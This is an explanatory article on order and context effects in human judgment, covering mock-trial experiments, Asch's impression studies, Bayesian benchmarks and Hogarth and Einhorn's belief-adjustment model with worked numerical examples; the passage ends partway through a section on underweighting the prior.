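# Order and context effects in judgment

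## What order and context effects are

Order effects and context effects are changes in a person's judgment caused by how material is arranged, such as which piece of evidence comes first, which question precedes another, or which other options are listed. Psychologists have studied them in experiments since at least the 1940s.

In a mock trial reported in *Defendant Should Have the Last Word*, Engel, Glöckner and Timme (2017) gave 332 people the case of Hans H., an employee accused of taking money from the company safe. Few people knew the access code, an eyewitness reported seeing him at the scene, and a car of the type he drove, uncommon in the region, had been there too. In his favour, somebody had seen him shortly afterwards in a place that was hard to reach in the time. Participants all read the same items, once each, on a screen without being able to go back, and then voted guilty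 or not guilty. The conviction rate was 33 per cent when the incriminating evidence came first and the exonerating evidence last, 58 per cent when the incriminating evidence came last, and 45 per cent when the two kinds were mixed throughout.

Those figures come from participants whom the experimenters also asked, halfway through, which way they were leaning. Among people not asked this, the study's regression estimates the two extreme shares at about 28 and 55 per cent, so the halfway question did not create the gap. The evidence for an effect on verdicts is still weaker than these figures suggest. In a smaller first study with 221 people, which compared only the incriminating-first and mixed orders, order changed the estimated probability of guilt, but the difference in verdicts could easily have been due to chance. Engel and colleagues warn against reading too much into the verdicts.

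They chose the topic because legal systems disagree about it. German criminal procedure gives the defendant the last word, while the federal rules in the United States let the prosecution answer the defence's closing argument. If the last speaker has an advantage, the two rules do not treat defendants alike. However, reading a short file once is very different from following a trial of several weeks, and the experiment does not show how much of the effect would remain in such a trial.

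An order effect is a change in a judgment that comes only from the sequence in which a person encounters the same items. In primacy, earlier items weigh more, and in recency, later items do. The jurors in the safe case showed recency. Pennington (1982), in *Witnesses and Their Testimony*, found primacy in another simulated trial, where guilty verdicts were most frequent when the strongest incriminating witnesses and testimony came first. Qiao and Lagnado, in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, describe the difference in terms of how much people adjust. A person who revises an opinion too little when new evidence arrives stays close to the early items, and one who revises it too much ends up close to the late ones. Engel, Timme and Glöckner (2020), in *Coherence-Based Reasoning and Order Effects in Legal Judgments*, start instead from the idea that people fit evidence into a coherent picture as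 they go, and note that this idea can predict either effect, depending on how one specifies it.

Accounts of order effects usually begin with Asch (1946), *Forming Impressions of Personality*. Asch read a list of traits to 34 people: intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn, envious. Another 24 people heard the list in reverse. The first group mostly described an able person with some shortcomings, while the second mostly described a "problem" whose difficulties got in the way of his abilities. Asch thought that the first words set a direction and that listeners fitted the later words to it, so "impulsive" sounded like energy after "intelligent" and like a defect after "envious". On this account, primacy occurs because the later words change meaning, not only because listeners pay less attention to them. The effect may be modest. A later study found only a small primacy effect,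 according to FORRT's *Forming impressions of personality*, an entry in an online record of replications.

A context effect is a change in the judgment of one item that comes from what surrounds it, such as earlier questions or other options. It can occur even when the order stays the same. Asch also described a person to one group as kind, wise, honest, calm and strong, and to another as cruel, shrewd, unscrupulous, calm and strong, then asked for synonyms of "strong". Only the first group offered words like "fearless" and "helpful", and only the second offered words like "ruthless" and "overbearing". "Strong" came last in both lists, so its position can't explain the difference.

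### Four things that can vary

The safe case varied the order of evidence about a single question. There was one thing to decide, and every item bore on it.

A survey is different because the respondent answers several questions, and each answer is a separate judgment. Somebody who has just rated her marriage may still be thinking about it when she rates her happiness with life as a whole. Her first answer is not a piece of evidence in a case, so a theory of how people add up evidence need not cover it. The 1992 model by the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn, the standard reference on the order of evidence, was not meant as a theory of questionnaires. The order of survey questions has its own literature and explanations, and it is a mistake to cite findings on the order of evidence as if they settled questions about survey order, or the reverse.

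Another kind of order effect comes from the order of the candidates themselves. These are the options for answering a single question, such as whom to vote for or which of two answers is better. The advantage comes from the position, so whoever is listed first on the ballot gets it. In the safe case, by contrast, only the evidence was presented in sequence, not the verdicts "guilty" and "not guilty".

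Context effects can also occur without any change in order. For example, a shopper who prefers the cheaper of two cameras may switch to the more expensive one after the shop adds a third that costs even more. Context can include an unrelated number that a person sees before making a numerical estimate. Psychologists call this number an anchor, and it can shift the estimate.

### Two benchmarks

To call any of this an error one needs a standard that the judgment fails to meet. For evidence the usual standard is Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that tells a person how far to revise a belief in the light of new information. The economist Daniel Benjamin sets it out in its most convenient form in a long review of the field, Benjamin (2018), in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*. For two rival hypotheses A and B and a piece of evidence E:

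$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(B \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

The last fraction is the prior odds, which is how much more probable A was than B before the evidence. The middle fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable this evidence would be if A were true than if B were. Their product is the new odds, which become the prior odds for the next piece of evidence.

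Suppose two jurors start with even odds, 1, that a defendant is guilty. One item of evidence is four times as probable if he is guilty as if he is not, so its likelihood ratio is 4. Another is half as probable if he is guilty, so its ratio is 1/2. The juror who hears the incriminating item first moves from odds of 1 to 4 and then to 2. The juror who hears the exonerating item first moves from 1 to 1/2 and then to 2. After one item they put the probability of guilt at 80 per cent and 33 per cent, but after both they agree on 67 per cent, because multiplication gives the same product in any order. A juror who waits and multiplies by both ratios at once also gets odds of 2.

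The example assumes that the two items are independent once one knows whether the defendant is guilty. Without that assumption, an item's ratio can depend on its position. If a second witness merely repeats what the first one told him, whichever of them speaks first may have a ratio of 4, and the other then adds nothing and has a ratio of 1. The product is 4 in either order. Bayes' rule therefore allows an item's weight to change with its position, but it requires the final belief to be the same in either order. In *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025) state that, for a court, the same two pieces of evidence must give the same probability of guilt in both orders.

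It takes only a small departure from the rule to break this. Benjamin describes biased updating by raising the likelihood ratio to a power c and the prior odds to a power d. Both equal 1 for someone who follows Bayes' rule, and a value below 1 means that the person gives that ingredient too little weight. When evidence arrives bit by bit, the prior odds at each step are the standing belief, the belief held just before the next piece of evidence, and the earlier evidence is already inside it. A first item with ratio L₁ and a second with ratio L₂ then take even odds to

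$$L_1^{\,cd} \times L_2^{\,c}$$

Only the first item is weighted by d. If d is below 1, the first item loses weight and the result is recency; if d is above 1, the result is primacy. Across experiments in which people reported a belief after each signal, Benjamin puts the average c at 0.53 and the average d at 0.88. Someone with those values would finish the example above at about 57 per cent if the incriminating item came first and about 60 per cent if it came last, where Bayes' rule gives 67 per cent. The difference between the orders is small compared with how far both fall short of Bayes' rule. A person with d equal to 1 and c equal to 0.53 would show no order effect and still be wrong, so reaching the same answer in both orders does not prove accuracy. Estimates of d range from 0.51 to 1.88 across studies, so the formula does not always imply recency.

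The benchmark for options is that the preference between two of them should not depend on whether a third is available. Theorists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA, and it has several formal versions. Neither benchmark directly covers the order of questions or candidates. There, the standard is that an opinion or a vote should follow what the person thinks of the issue or candidate, regardless of its position on the page. Whether a reasonable person must always meet these standards is disputed, because the order or the set of options can itself carry information.

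### How researchers isolate an effect

To test whether order affects verdicts, an experimenter keeps the items the same and randomly assigns jurors to hear them in one order or the other. Strict and lenient jurors then fall into both groups in about equal proportion, so a difference in verdicts larger than chance would produce must come from the order. The safe case used this method, which is called random assignment. Comparing real trials in which the defence spoke first with those in which it spoke last would tell us little, because the cases, lawyers and jurors would also differ.

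If an experiment uses only two orders and convictions drop when a particular witness speaks last, the cause could be the last position or the witness who came just before. Counterbalancing addresses this by using different orders equally often, so that no item always has the same position or always follows the same item. Enescu and Kuhn filmed a mock trial with a forensic expert, an eyewitness and an alibi witness in all six possible orders, and sent it to 1,831 Swiss criminal judges. Significantly fewer judges convicted when an eyewitness for the defence came last. Complete counterbalancing soon becomes impractical as items are added. The twelve pieces of information in the safe case could be arranged in about 479 million orders, so most experimenters use only a few, often one order and its reverse.

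Researchers who are not studying order effects may also counterbalance so that these effects cancel in the average. This works if the effects are equal and opposite, but each individual judgment is still as biased as before.

The experimenter must also decide whether each person sees one order or both. In a between-subjects design, each person sees one order and the experimenter compares the groups. Participants can't guess the study's purpose by comparing the two orders, but the design needs many people and can't show how the other order would have affected any one of them. In a within-subjects design, the same person sees both orders, so the experimenter can compare that person's two judgments, but the person may remember the first version when judging the second. Wojciechowski and colleagues, who used summaries of real criminal cases, ran a pilot in which the same students saw each case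 twice, three weeks apart and with the names changed. Many still recognised the cases. In the main study, each participant therefore saw every case only once, some with the incriminating half first and others with the exonerating half first. Some findings hold under both designs. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports recency in both between-subjects and within-subjects experiments whenever the items of evidence conflicted.

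Asch also tried a within-subjects version. He read the unfavourable order to 24 new people, had them write a sketch, and then read them the favourable order. Fourteen said their impression had changed and ten said it had not, some of whom explained that they had waited for the whole list before making up their minds. Everybody heard the two orders in the same sequence, so the experiment was not counterbalanced, and a few people may have reported a change because they thought they were expected to. But it does show that the order mattered to some people and apparently not to others, which two group averages could not show.

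Order can also affect people in opposite directions. In another of Asch's lists, "evasive" followed six favourable or neutral traits. Some listeners pushed the word into the background or left it out, while others said it had overturned their whole idea of the person. Engel and colleagues describe a 1990 jury experiment by Saul Kassin and others in which one of the lawyers explained an ambiguous piece of evidence either before or after it was presented. Participants who enjoy effortful thinking were swayed more by an explanation that came before, and the rest more by one that came after. If a study included equal numbers of both kinds of people, and the effects were equally strong, the two orders would give the same conviction rate, and the average effect would be zero even though order had influenced every juror. A between-subjects study can detect this only if the researcher measured the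 relevant trait.

Opposite order effects can also cancel out within one person. According to Benjamin, some experiments find that early signals count for more than those in the middle of a sequence, and others find that the latest signals do. The same person could show both effects, but the usual comparison between an order and its reverse shows only which is stronger. For example, a juror might hear four items of equal strength, two for guilt and two against, and give the first and last items a weight of 3 and the middle ones a weight of 1. If the two items for guilt come first, each side scores 3 + 1 = 4. If they come last, each side again scores 4, so a study comparing these orders would find no effect. But if one item for guilt comes first and the other comes last, the score is 6 to 2 in favor of guilt.

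## Hogarth and Einhorn's model of belief updating

Asch's listeners gave most weight to the words they heard first, but the jurors in the safe case gave more weight to what they read last. By the 1980s psychologists had many results of both kinds, and others in which order made no difference. Hogarth and Einhorn proposed a single model to predict when each result would occur, and its best-known version is in their 1992 paper *Order Effects in Belief Updating*. In the model, the effect of order on conflicting evidence depends on whether people state a belief after every item or only at the end, how complex the items are, and how many there are.

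The belief-adjustment model follows one person who revises a belief in one hypothesis as evidence arrives. The belief runs from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). At each step,

$$S_k = S_{k-1} + w_k\,[\,s(x_k) - R\,]$$

Here S_{k−1} is the standing belief and S_k is the belief after item k. s(x_k) is the value the person gives the item, which may differ from the value a statistician would give it. She compares that value with a reference point, R, and the weight w_k, between 0 and 1, is the share of the difference she adds to her belief. Hogarth and Einhorn call the standing belief the anchor, but it is unrelated to the arbitrary numbers used in research on numerical anchors.

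### Two ways to code evidence

The reference point, R, depends on how the person reads the evidence. In evaluation coding, the person treats each item as evidence for or against the hypothesis. R is 0 and the item's value lies between −1 and +1, so a positive item raises the belief whatever its previous level. For example, an eyewitness's testimony that the accused was near the safe raises a juror's belief in his guilt whether the juror previously put it at 20 or 90 per cent.

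In estimation coding, the item is itself an estimate on the same scale as the belief, and the person compares it with what she already thinks. R is then the standing belief, and the equation becomes a weighted average:

$$S_k = (1-w_k)\,S_{k-1} + w_k\,s(x_k)$$

A traveller does something like this when she judges a hotel from other guests' ratings out of ten. A 7 raises her opinion if it was at 5 and lowers it if it was at 9.

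The idea that people average is older than the model. In *Averaging Rules and Adjustment Processes*, Lopes (1981) argued that people average without meaning to, by holding a running judgment, noticing whether the new item is higher or lower, and moving part of the way towards it. She tested this with a task in which averaging and Bayes' rule would move the judgment in opposite directions. In one experiment, 39 students imagined that they were machinists. A milling machine was faulty, and either 75 per cent of its parts came out slightly too large or 75 per cent came out slightly too small. The students saw a sample of ten parts and rated which fault was more likely, then saw ten more parts from the same machine and revised the rating.

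Suppose the first sample has nine large parts and the second has six. Six large parts out of ten are nine times as probable from the machine that mills too large as from the other, so by Bayes' rule the student should become more confident. A student who averages becomes less confident, because six out of ten is a weaker sign than nine. Lopes found errors in the direction averaging would produce, in this experiment and in a similar one with 41 students. The students' first ratings were close to the proportion of large parts in the sample, which suggests that they used the proportion as their answer.

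Uninformative evidence also distinguishes the two codings. In evaluation coding its value is 0, so it doesn't change belief, whereas in estimation coding its value is in the middle of the scale, so it moves a confident person's belief back towards neutral. Lopes describes experiments from the 1970s in which people who saw uninformative samples did move back towards neutral, although under Bayes' rule their beliefs should not have changed.

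### The contrast assumption

Hogarth and Einhorn assume that evidence has more effect the more it contrasts with the standing belief. A strong belief has a long way to fall and a weak one has a long way to rise. The weight is therefore

$$w_k = \begin{cases}\alpha\,S_{k-1} & \text{if } s(x_k)\le R\\[2pt] \beta\,(1-S_{k-1}) & \text{if } s(x_k)>R\end{cases}$$

The parameters α and β, each between 0 and 1, are the person's sensitivity to negative and positive evidence, respectively. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, describe this as a contrast or surprise effect.

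Consider a juror who uses evaluation coding, has both sensitivities at 1 and starts with a belief in guilt of 0.5. She hears one incriminating item worth +0.6 and one exonerating item worth −0.6.

| Order | After the first item | After the second item |
|---|---|---|
| +0.6, then −0.6 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80 | 0.80 − 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.32 |
| −0.6, then +0.6 | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.20 | 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.68 |

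She ends up thinking that the defendant is probably innocent or probably guilty, depending on which of the same two items came last. Under Bayes' rule, an item that moves a belief from 0.5 to 0.8 has a likelihood ratio of 4, and one that moves it from 0.5 to 0.2 has a ratio of 1/4. Together they would return her to 0.5 in either order.

The recency in this example does not depend on the particular numbers. For a positive item of size p and a negative item of size n, some algebra shows that the final belief is higher by

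$$\alpha\,\beta\,p\,n$$

when the positive item comes last. In the example this is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, the gap between 0.68 and 0.32. The starting belief drops out, so the model predicts the same gap for a juror who began suspicious and for one who began trusting. It also predicts a larger gap for stronger items, and *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* reports that recency did grow when the conflicting items lay further apart in value.

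The contrast assumption produces all of this recency. If the weight stayed the same at every step, the juror would add and subtract the same amounts in either order and end with the same belief.

When the evidence all points the same way, order makes no difference. Items of +0.6 and +0.2 move the juror's belief from 0.5 to 0.80 and then to 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.84. In the reverse order, they move it to 0.60 and then to 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.6 = 0.84. Each positive item removes a fixed fraction of the remaining doubt. Her doubt starts at 0.5, and one item leaves 40 per cent of it while the other leaves 80 per cent. In either order, her final doubt is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.16, which corresponds to a belief of 0.84. Similarly, each negative item removes a fixed fraction of the remaining belief.

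This result holds only with evaluation coding. Suppose the juror codes by estimation instead and receives two estimates, 0.9 and 0.6, both more incriminating than her starting belief of 0.5. If 0.9 comes first, she rises to 0.70 and then falls to 0.63, because the weaker estimate is now below her current belief. If 0.6 comes first, she rises to 0.55 and then to about 0.71, so there is recency even though the evidence is consistent.

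The contrast assumption also differs sharply from Bayes' rule near certainty. Under Bayes' rule, someone who is 99 per cent sure and meets contrary evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1/4 should still be 96 per cent sure. In the model, with full sensitivity (α = 1), an item worth −0.6 lowers the same person's belief from 0.99 to about 0.40. It's hard to believe that people abandon near-certainties so easily, and a modeller who wants to avoid this result has to give them a low α.

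### Earlier versions

The contrast idea appears in a report for the US Office of Naval Research, where Einhorn and Hogarth (1983), in *A Theory of Diagnostic Inference*, studied how people judge causes. A hammer strikes a watch and the glass breaks. People think that the blow probably broke it, until somebody mentions another possible cause, such as a flaw in the glass. Each alternative lowers belief in the original explanation:

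$$S_k = S_{k-1} - S_{k-1}^{\,\alpha}\; s(Z_k)$$

Here s(Z_k) is how plausible alternative k would be if it were the only explanation. Even a good alternative hardly lowers belief in an explanation that was already weakly believed, because that belief has little room to fall. In this version α is an exponent of 0 or more. A larger α means a smaller weight on contrary evidence, which is the opposite of its meaning in the 1992 model. When α is 1, the weight equals the standing belief, and the equation matches the 1992 model for negative evidence with full sensitivity.

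With other exponents, consistent evidence does produce an order effect. If α is 2 and belief starts at 0.8, alternatives with strengths of 0.6 and 0.2 reduce it to about 0.38 when the stronger comes first and 0.40 when it comes last. The later prediction that order does not matter for consistent evidence therefore requires the weight to be exactly proportional to the current belief, which is a stricter condition than strong beliefs losing more than weak ones.

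To test the equation, Einhorn and Hogarth asked people how strong an explanation was, then asked again after presenting each of two alternative explanations. They used the first two answers to estimate α and predict the third. Across two scenarios and different arrangements of hypotheses and alternatives, the predictions were off by an average of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The fit was close, but every alternative counted against the original explanation, so the experiment could not show whether conflicting evidence produces recency.

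For witnesses who contradict each other, the same report uses a different formula. It starts from the proportion of witnesses who support a hypothesis and adjusts for other results one might imagine. The formula's only inputs are the number of witnesses on each side and parameters for the credibility of the source and the person's attitude to ambiguity, so the order in which the witnesses spoke can't affect the answer.

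According to Ibrahim and Shehata, a 1985 version of the model implied that people reach more extreme judgments when they consider evidence pointing one way all at once than when they take it item by item, and Einhorn and Hogarth called this a dilution effect. The worked example shows how it could arise. Taking +0.6 and +0.2 one at a time brought the juror to 0.84. If she added them up to +0.8 and adjusted once from 0.5, she would reach 0.90, because the second item has less effect when the first has already raised her belief. Ibrahim and Shehata looked for the effect in asset valuations by 120 MBA students and found no significant difference.

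### Answering only at the end

A person who gives only an end-of-sequence response can wait for all the evidence and make a single adjustment. The equation for this is

$$S_k = S_0 + w_k\,[\,s(x_1,\dots,x_k) - R\,]$$

where S₀ is the starting belief and s(x₁, …, x_k) is one overall value for the evidence, perhaps an average. If the person already held S₀ before the evidence began, and the overall value treats every item alike, order can't matter. Primacy enters when she has no opinion of her own and the first item supplies her starting belief. She then lumps the later items together and adjusts for them once.

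Suppose that a listener hears Asch's list of six traits, takes the first, "intelligent", as her starting impression, averages the other five, and moves halfway towards that average. The first trait then makes up half of her final impression and each of the others a tenth. She would have to move at least five-sixths of the way for the first trait to lose its advantage.

In the model, the same evidence can produce opposite order effects depending on whether people revise their belief after each item or only at the end. For example, two estimates might be 0.8 and 0.2, with estimation coding and sensitivities of 0.5. A person who starts at 0.5 and revises after each estimate finishes at about 0.47 if the high estimate came first and 0.53 if it came last, which is recency. A person who waits, takes the first estimate as her starting belief and adjusts once for the other finishes at 0.56 if the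 high estimate came first and 0.44 if it came last, which is primacy. The effect reverses because the first estimate only adjusts an existing belief in the step-by-step case but becomes the starting belief in the end-of-sequence case.

However, the equation does not guarantee primacy at the end of a sequence. With both sensitivities at 1 instead of 0.5, the person who waits would finish at 0.32 and 0.68, which is recency again. In this example, primacy appears only when the sensitivities are below 0.625. The prediction of primacy therefore also assumes that people adjust only modestly from where they start.

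Complexity changes how people form a judgment even when the question stays the same. People can keep six adjectives in mind and judge them together, but this is much harder with six paragraphs of testimony, so a juror is likely to revise her opinion as she reads, whether or not anyone asks for it. Although she gives only one answer at the end, she has reached it step by step, so the model predicts recency. This fits the safe case, where jurors showed recency even when nobody had asked for their view halfway through.

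Hogarth and Einhorn expect people to tire or lose interest during a long series, so that α and β fall as the items accumulate. Suppose that the juror in the earlier example has a sensitivity of 1 for her first item and only 0.4 for her second. With +0.6 first, she goes to 0.80 and then to about 0.61. With −0.6 first, she goes to 0.20 and then to about 0.39. Her recency has turned into primacy because, although the second item still contrasts with her belief, she pays it much less attention. If her sensitivity fell only to 0.625, the effects of contrast and reduced attention would cancel out, and both orders would end at 0.5. The model therefore predicts a drift towards primacy in long series, and the size of the drift depends on how quickly people lose interest.

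For conflicting evidence, these assumptions give the following predictions.

| Series | Items | Step-by-step response | End-of-sequence response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Simple | Recency | Primacy |
| Short | Complex | Recency | Recency |
| Long | Simple or complex | Drift towards primacy | Drift towards primacy |

The model predicts no order effect for short series of consistent evidence with step-by-step responses and evaluation coding. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) attributes the prediction about consistent evidence to a 1989 version of the model as well.

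### How well the predictions fit

Hogarth and Einhorn sorted earlier experiments by the features in the table in their 1992 paper. They counted a series of up to 12 items as short and one of 17 or more as long. Short series of simple items had mostly produced primacy when people answered at the end, while step-by-step responses had produced recency. The model's agreement with these results is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be, because Hogarth and Einhorn knew the results when they chose the model's assumptions.

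Hogarth and Einhorn's new experiments are a better test. People read short scenarios about the cause of some outcome, then received further items that supported or undermined the explanation. When they gave a judgment after each item, conflicting items produced a recency effect and consistent items produced no order effect, as the contrast assumption implies.

Other researchers soon took up the model. Zhang, Johnson and Wang (1996), in *Order Effects and Frequency Learning in Belief Updating*, found the predicted recency when students judged whether an approaching aircraft was hostile. Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues, in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, tested the model on experts. It also became a standard framework in accounting, where Kahle, Pinsker and Pennington (2005), in *Belief Revision in Accounting*, describe some of the results as mixed and observe that most of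 the studies examined one variable at a time. This is a serious gap because the table makes predictions for combinations of variables. A study that varies only the response mode, for example, can't show whether the effect of response mode depends on complexity.

### What the model leaves open

To use the equation, a researcher must know what value each person gives each item of evidence, and people can disagree about this even in simple tasks. In Lopes's experiment with 41 students, a working machine made large and small parts equally often, while a broken one made 75 per cent large parts. The working machine is about 38 times as likely as the broken one to produce a sample with three large parts and seven small ones, but only about 4 times as likely to produce a sample with five of each. Fifteen students ranked such samples correctly as evidence that the machine was working. Twelve ranked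 them in the reverse order, apparently because an even split looked more typical of a working machine, and eleven mixed the two approaches. A model that assigned everybody the same values would predict the wrong order effects for many of them.

The researcher must also know which coding people used, because consistent evidence produces no order effect under one and recency under the other. Often the researcher can't tell this from the task. *Adaptation to recent outcomes attenuates the lasting effect of initial experience* considers the model as an explanation for choices in a game where players inflate balloons. The players could have coded each outcome as better or worse than their earlier experience, or combined the outcomes into a running estimate. They made a decision at every pump, but they could still have relied on an overall impression of several balloons. Each combination of these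 possibilities can lead to a different prediction, and researchers can't tell from the choices alone which one applies.

The boundaries in the table are also loose. A series of 14 items is neither short nor long by Hogarth and Einhorn's count, and there is no general measure of complexity. Pennington's simulated trial, for example, produced primacy. The model predicts recency for a short trial because testimony is complex, but a defender could say that the trial was long and the jurors had tired. Without a measure of the jurors' attention, this would be an explanation after the fact, and a similar one could account for almost any result.

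The model is easiest to refute when a researcher fixes the test conditions in advance by having a separate group rate the items, choosing evidence that clearly counts for or against a hypothesis, keeping the series short, and asking for a belief after each item. If the evidence conflicts, the model then predicts recency for any constant, positive values of the sensitivities α and β. If people consistently showed primacy instead, changing α or β could not make the model fit the results.

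## How the order of evidence moves belief in experiments

The 1993 experiments in *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* supported one prediction of Hogarth and Einhorn's model. When items of evidence conflicted, the later ones had more influence on participants' beliefs. This recency effect appeared even after the experimenters had trained participants to understand the task and assess the items better, so confusion about the instructions is unlikely to be the cause.

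In the same experiments, the size of the recency effect depended mainly on how far apart two items were in value, regardless of whether they conflicted or pointed the same way. A strong positive item and a weak positive item could therefore produce recency, although the model predicts that their order makes no difference under evaluation coding. The model does predict recency for consistent items under estimation coding, so it could explain the result if participants coded the items that way, but the experimenters had set the tasks up as evaluation tasks.

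### Air-defence officers

Leonard Adelman and his colleagues tested the model on people whose job is to judge whether an approaching aircraft is friendly or hostile. In a 1993 pencil-and-paper study, trained air-defence personnel showed the predicted recency. In a 1996 simulator study, officers who operated the Patriot missile system showed primacy instead.

The model can produce primacy with step-by-step responses if people pay less attention as the evidence accumulates, but officers tracking a possible attacker seem unlikely to do that. Adelman, in *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing*, a talk about the Patriot research, proposes that experienced officers reinterpret a cue in light of earlier ones. The result is primacy if they can explain the latest cue away and recency if they can't.

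Suppose an aircraft gives the correct friendly radio signal and then leaves its safe corridor. An officer who already thinks it is friendly may blame the detour on damage or bad weather, so the detour hardly changes his mind. Another officer sees the detour first, takes the aircraft for an enemy, and decides that the later signal is a trick. Both officers saw the same two cues, but each reached the conclusion suggested by the cue he saw first. If the last cue is an attack on a friendly position, however, neither officer can explain it away.

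This resembles Asch's idea that "impulsive" means something different after "intelligent" than after "envious". It conflicts with an assumption researchers normally make when they apply Hogarth and Einhorn's equation, that an item has the same value wherever it appears. Under Bayes' rule, the detour can mean less after the signal, but both officers should still finish with the same belief.

Reinterpretation could explain almost any result if researchers decided which cues the officers could explain away only after seeing the results. A stricter test would have other officers rate beforehand how easily each cue could be explained away. The recency and primacy effects also come from separate studies, so comparing them can't show that the simulator caused the reversal.

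### Jurors who answer at different times

For complex material, the model predicts recency whether people answer after every item or only at the end. Qiao and Lagnado tested this with 159 people recruited online and a case loosely based on that of Sally Clark, an English solicitor whom a jury wrongly convicted of killing her two baby sons. The file had four pieces of evidence for the prosecution and four for the defence, and either side could come first. Eighty-one people saw the pieces one at a time and gave a probability of guilt and a verdict after each. The other 78 saw each side's evidence as a set and answered after each set.

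The group that answered after every piece of evidence showed clear recency. Their final probability of guilt averaged 0.67 when the prosecution came last and 0.48 when the defence did, and their verdicts also showed recency. In the group that judged whole sets, order made no reliable difference to the probabilities or the verdicts. The effect of order differed significantly between the two groups.

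The second group's answers contradict the model's prediction for complex tasks. Qiao and Lagnado think their file counts as complex by Hogarth and Einhorn's definition, but concede it may not have been demanding enough to make people revise their beliefs item by item. They suggest that these jurors reasoned as described by the story model of Nancy Pennington (not the Pennington of the 1982 trial study) and Reid Hastie. In this model, jurors look for a story that explains all the evidence, so the order of the two sides should matter little.

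The jurors in the safe case, however, showed recency even when they gave their view only at the end. They had read the items one at a time, whereas Qiao and Lagnado's second group received four at once. The new experiment therefore changed both how often people answered and how they received the evidence, and it can't show which change removed the order effect. The second group also answered between the two sets, so they did not respond only at the end of the sequence.

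In Qiao and Lagnado's second study, 93 people judged the first side's evidence piece by piece and the second side's as a set. Their final estimates of the probability of guilt averaged 61 per cent with the prosecution last and 55 per cent with the defence last, a difference that chance could easily produce. Qiao and Lagnado conclude that the last speaker gains an advantage only when jurors judge that speaker's evidence piece by piece. Both studies fit this conclusion, but the second had no comparison group that judged everything piece by piece, and it could have missed a modest effect.

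Participants also estimated how likely the evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if she were not. From these estimates and each person's previous belief, Qiao and Lagnado calculated what the person should believe next under Bayes' rule. In the piece-by-piece group, beliefs did not differ significantly from the calculated ones at any stage, yet the group ended up with strong recency. One possible reason is that the same piece of evidence seemed stronger when it came later. The error would then lie in how people assessed the evidence, not in how they combined it with their belief. Alternatively, participants may have departed from the rule at each stage by too little to detect, but by enough to add up over all eight stages.

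### Who shows an order effect

Sarnoff (2025), in *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, gave the same people the same evidence in several orders, which can show whether everybody is a little sensitive to order or a few people are very sensitive. Participants judged which of two ten-card decks, one mostly blue and the other mostly orange, a wheel had selected. They drew four cards one at a time, putting each back, and stated the probability of each deck after every draw. The majority colour made up six cards in each deck for some participants and eight for others.

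The important sequences had three cards of one colour and one odd card of the other. With the six-card majority, people's final belief in the better-supported deck was about 10 percentage points lower when the odd card came last than when it came earlier. Moving the odd card between second and third place changed belief by only 1 point.

Sarnoff then used a statistical procedure to sort participants into two groups by their pattern of answers. Fourteen of the 47 participants answered 38 points lower on average when the odd card came last, and the other 33 showed no order effect. With the eight-card majority, 11 of 48 people fell into the order-dependent group. The average effect of 10 points therefore described almost everyone poorly.

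The order-dependent people adjusted their estimates in the right direction after a conflicting last card, but much too far. Three blue cards followed by an orange one still favour the mostly blue deck. When six of that deck's cards are blue, its probability by Bayes' rule is 69 per cent, but these people often put it below 50 per cent. When the orange card came third and another blue one followed, they finished within a few points of the correct answer, so the error lasted only until the next card.

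Sarnoff also tested an assumption shared by Bayes' rule and Hogarth and Einhorn's step-by-step equation. If a juror is 80 per cent sure, the next independent piece of evidence should move her by the same amount whether she reached that figure by hearing witnesses or was given it at the start. Sarnoff calls this prior sufficiency, because it treats her current belief as a sufficient summary of the past. A person can satisfy this assumption and still show order effects, or violate it and show none.

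To test whether a person's current belief summarises the cards they have already seen, Sarnoff gave the same participants a set of one-card problems after the sequences. Each problem gave a starting probability between 50 and 95 per cent, and participants stated what they would believe after a blue card and after an orange one. Sarnoff matched each step of a person's sequence to the one-card problem with the same card and the same, or nearest, starting probability. If the belief summarised the earlier cards, the two answers should have agreed.

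When the fourth card agreed with the majority, people were more confident in the sequence than in the matching problem, by 6.9 points with the six-card majority and 13.6 with the eight-card majority. Even people who showed no order effect gave more extreme answers in the sequences. The order-dependent group reacted far less to a conflicting card in a one-card problem than to the same card at the end of a sequence. The contrast between the card and the starting belief was about the same in both cases, so this is evidence against the contrast assumption as an explanation of their behaviour.

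The one-card problems always came after the sequences, so practice or tiredness might explain part of the gap. A comparison between groups avoids this problem. For one group, the experimenter set the starting probability at 60 per cent. The other group began at 50 per cent, drew one card and correctly raised their estimate to 60. Both groups then saw the same three cards. In the three sequences with one odd card, the group that had drawn the first card ended between 4 and 9 percentage points higher.

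Sarnoff's explanation is that people respond to the whole collection of cards, including how many they have seen. Two blue cards and an orange one support the blue deck as much as a single blue card does, but people seemed to become more confident as cards accumulated. The screen showed all the cards drawn so far, which made it easy to consider them together. Jurors have no such display, so the result may not carry over to a trial.

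### Too little weight on the prior

Recency can also arise without the contrast assumption if people underweight their prior, the belief they held before the latest item. Psychologists call this base-rate neglect in a single problem, as when a doctor trusts a positive test without considering how rare the disease is. In a sequence, it corresponds to a power d below 1 in Benjamin's formula for biased updating.

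If one works with the logarithm of the odds, this power becomes a multiplier. Leaving the new evidence at full weight,

$$\log O_k = d\,\log O_{k-1} + \log L_k$$

where O_{k−1} and O_k are the odds before and after item k, and L_k is the item's likelihood ratio.

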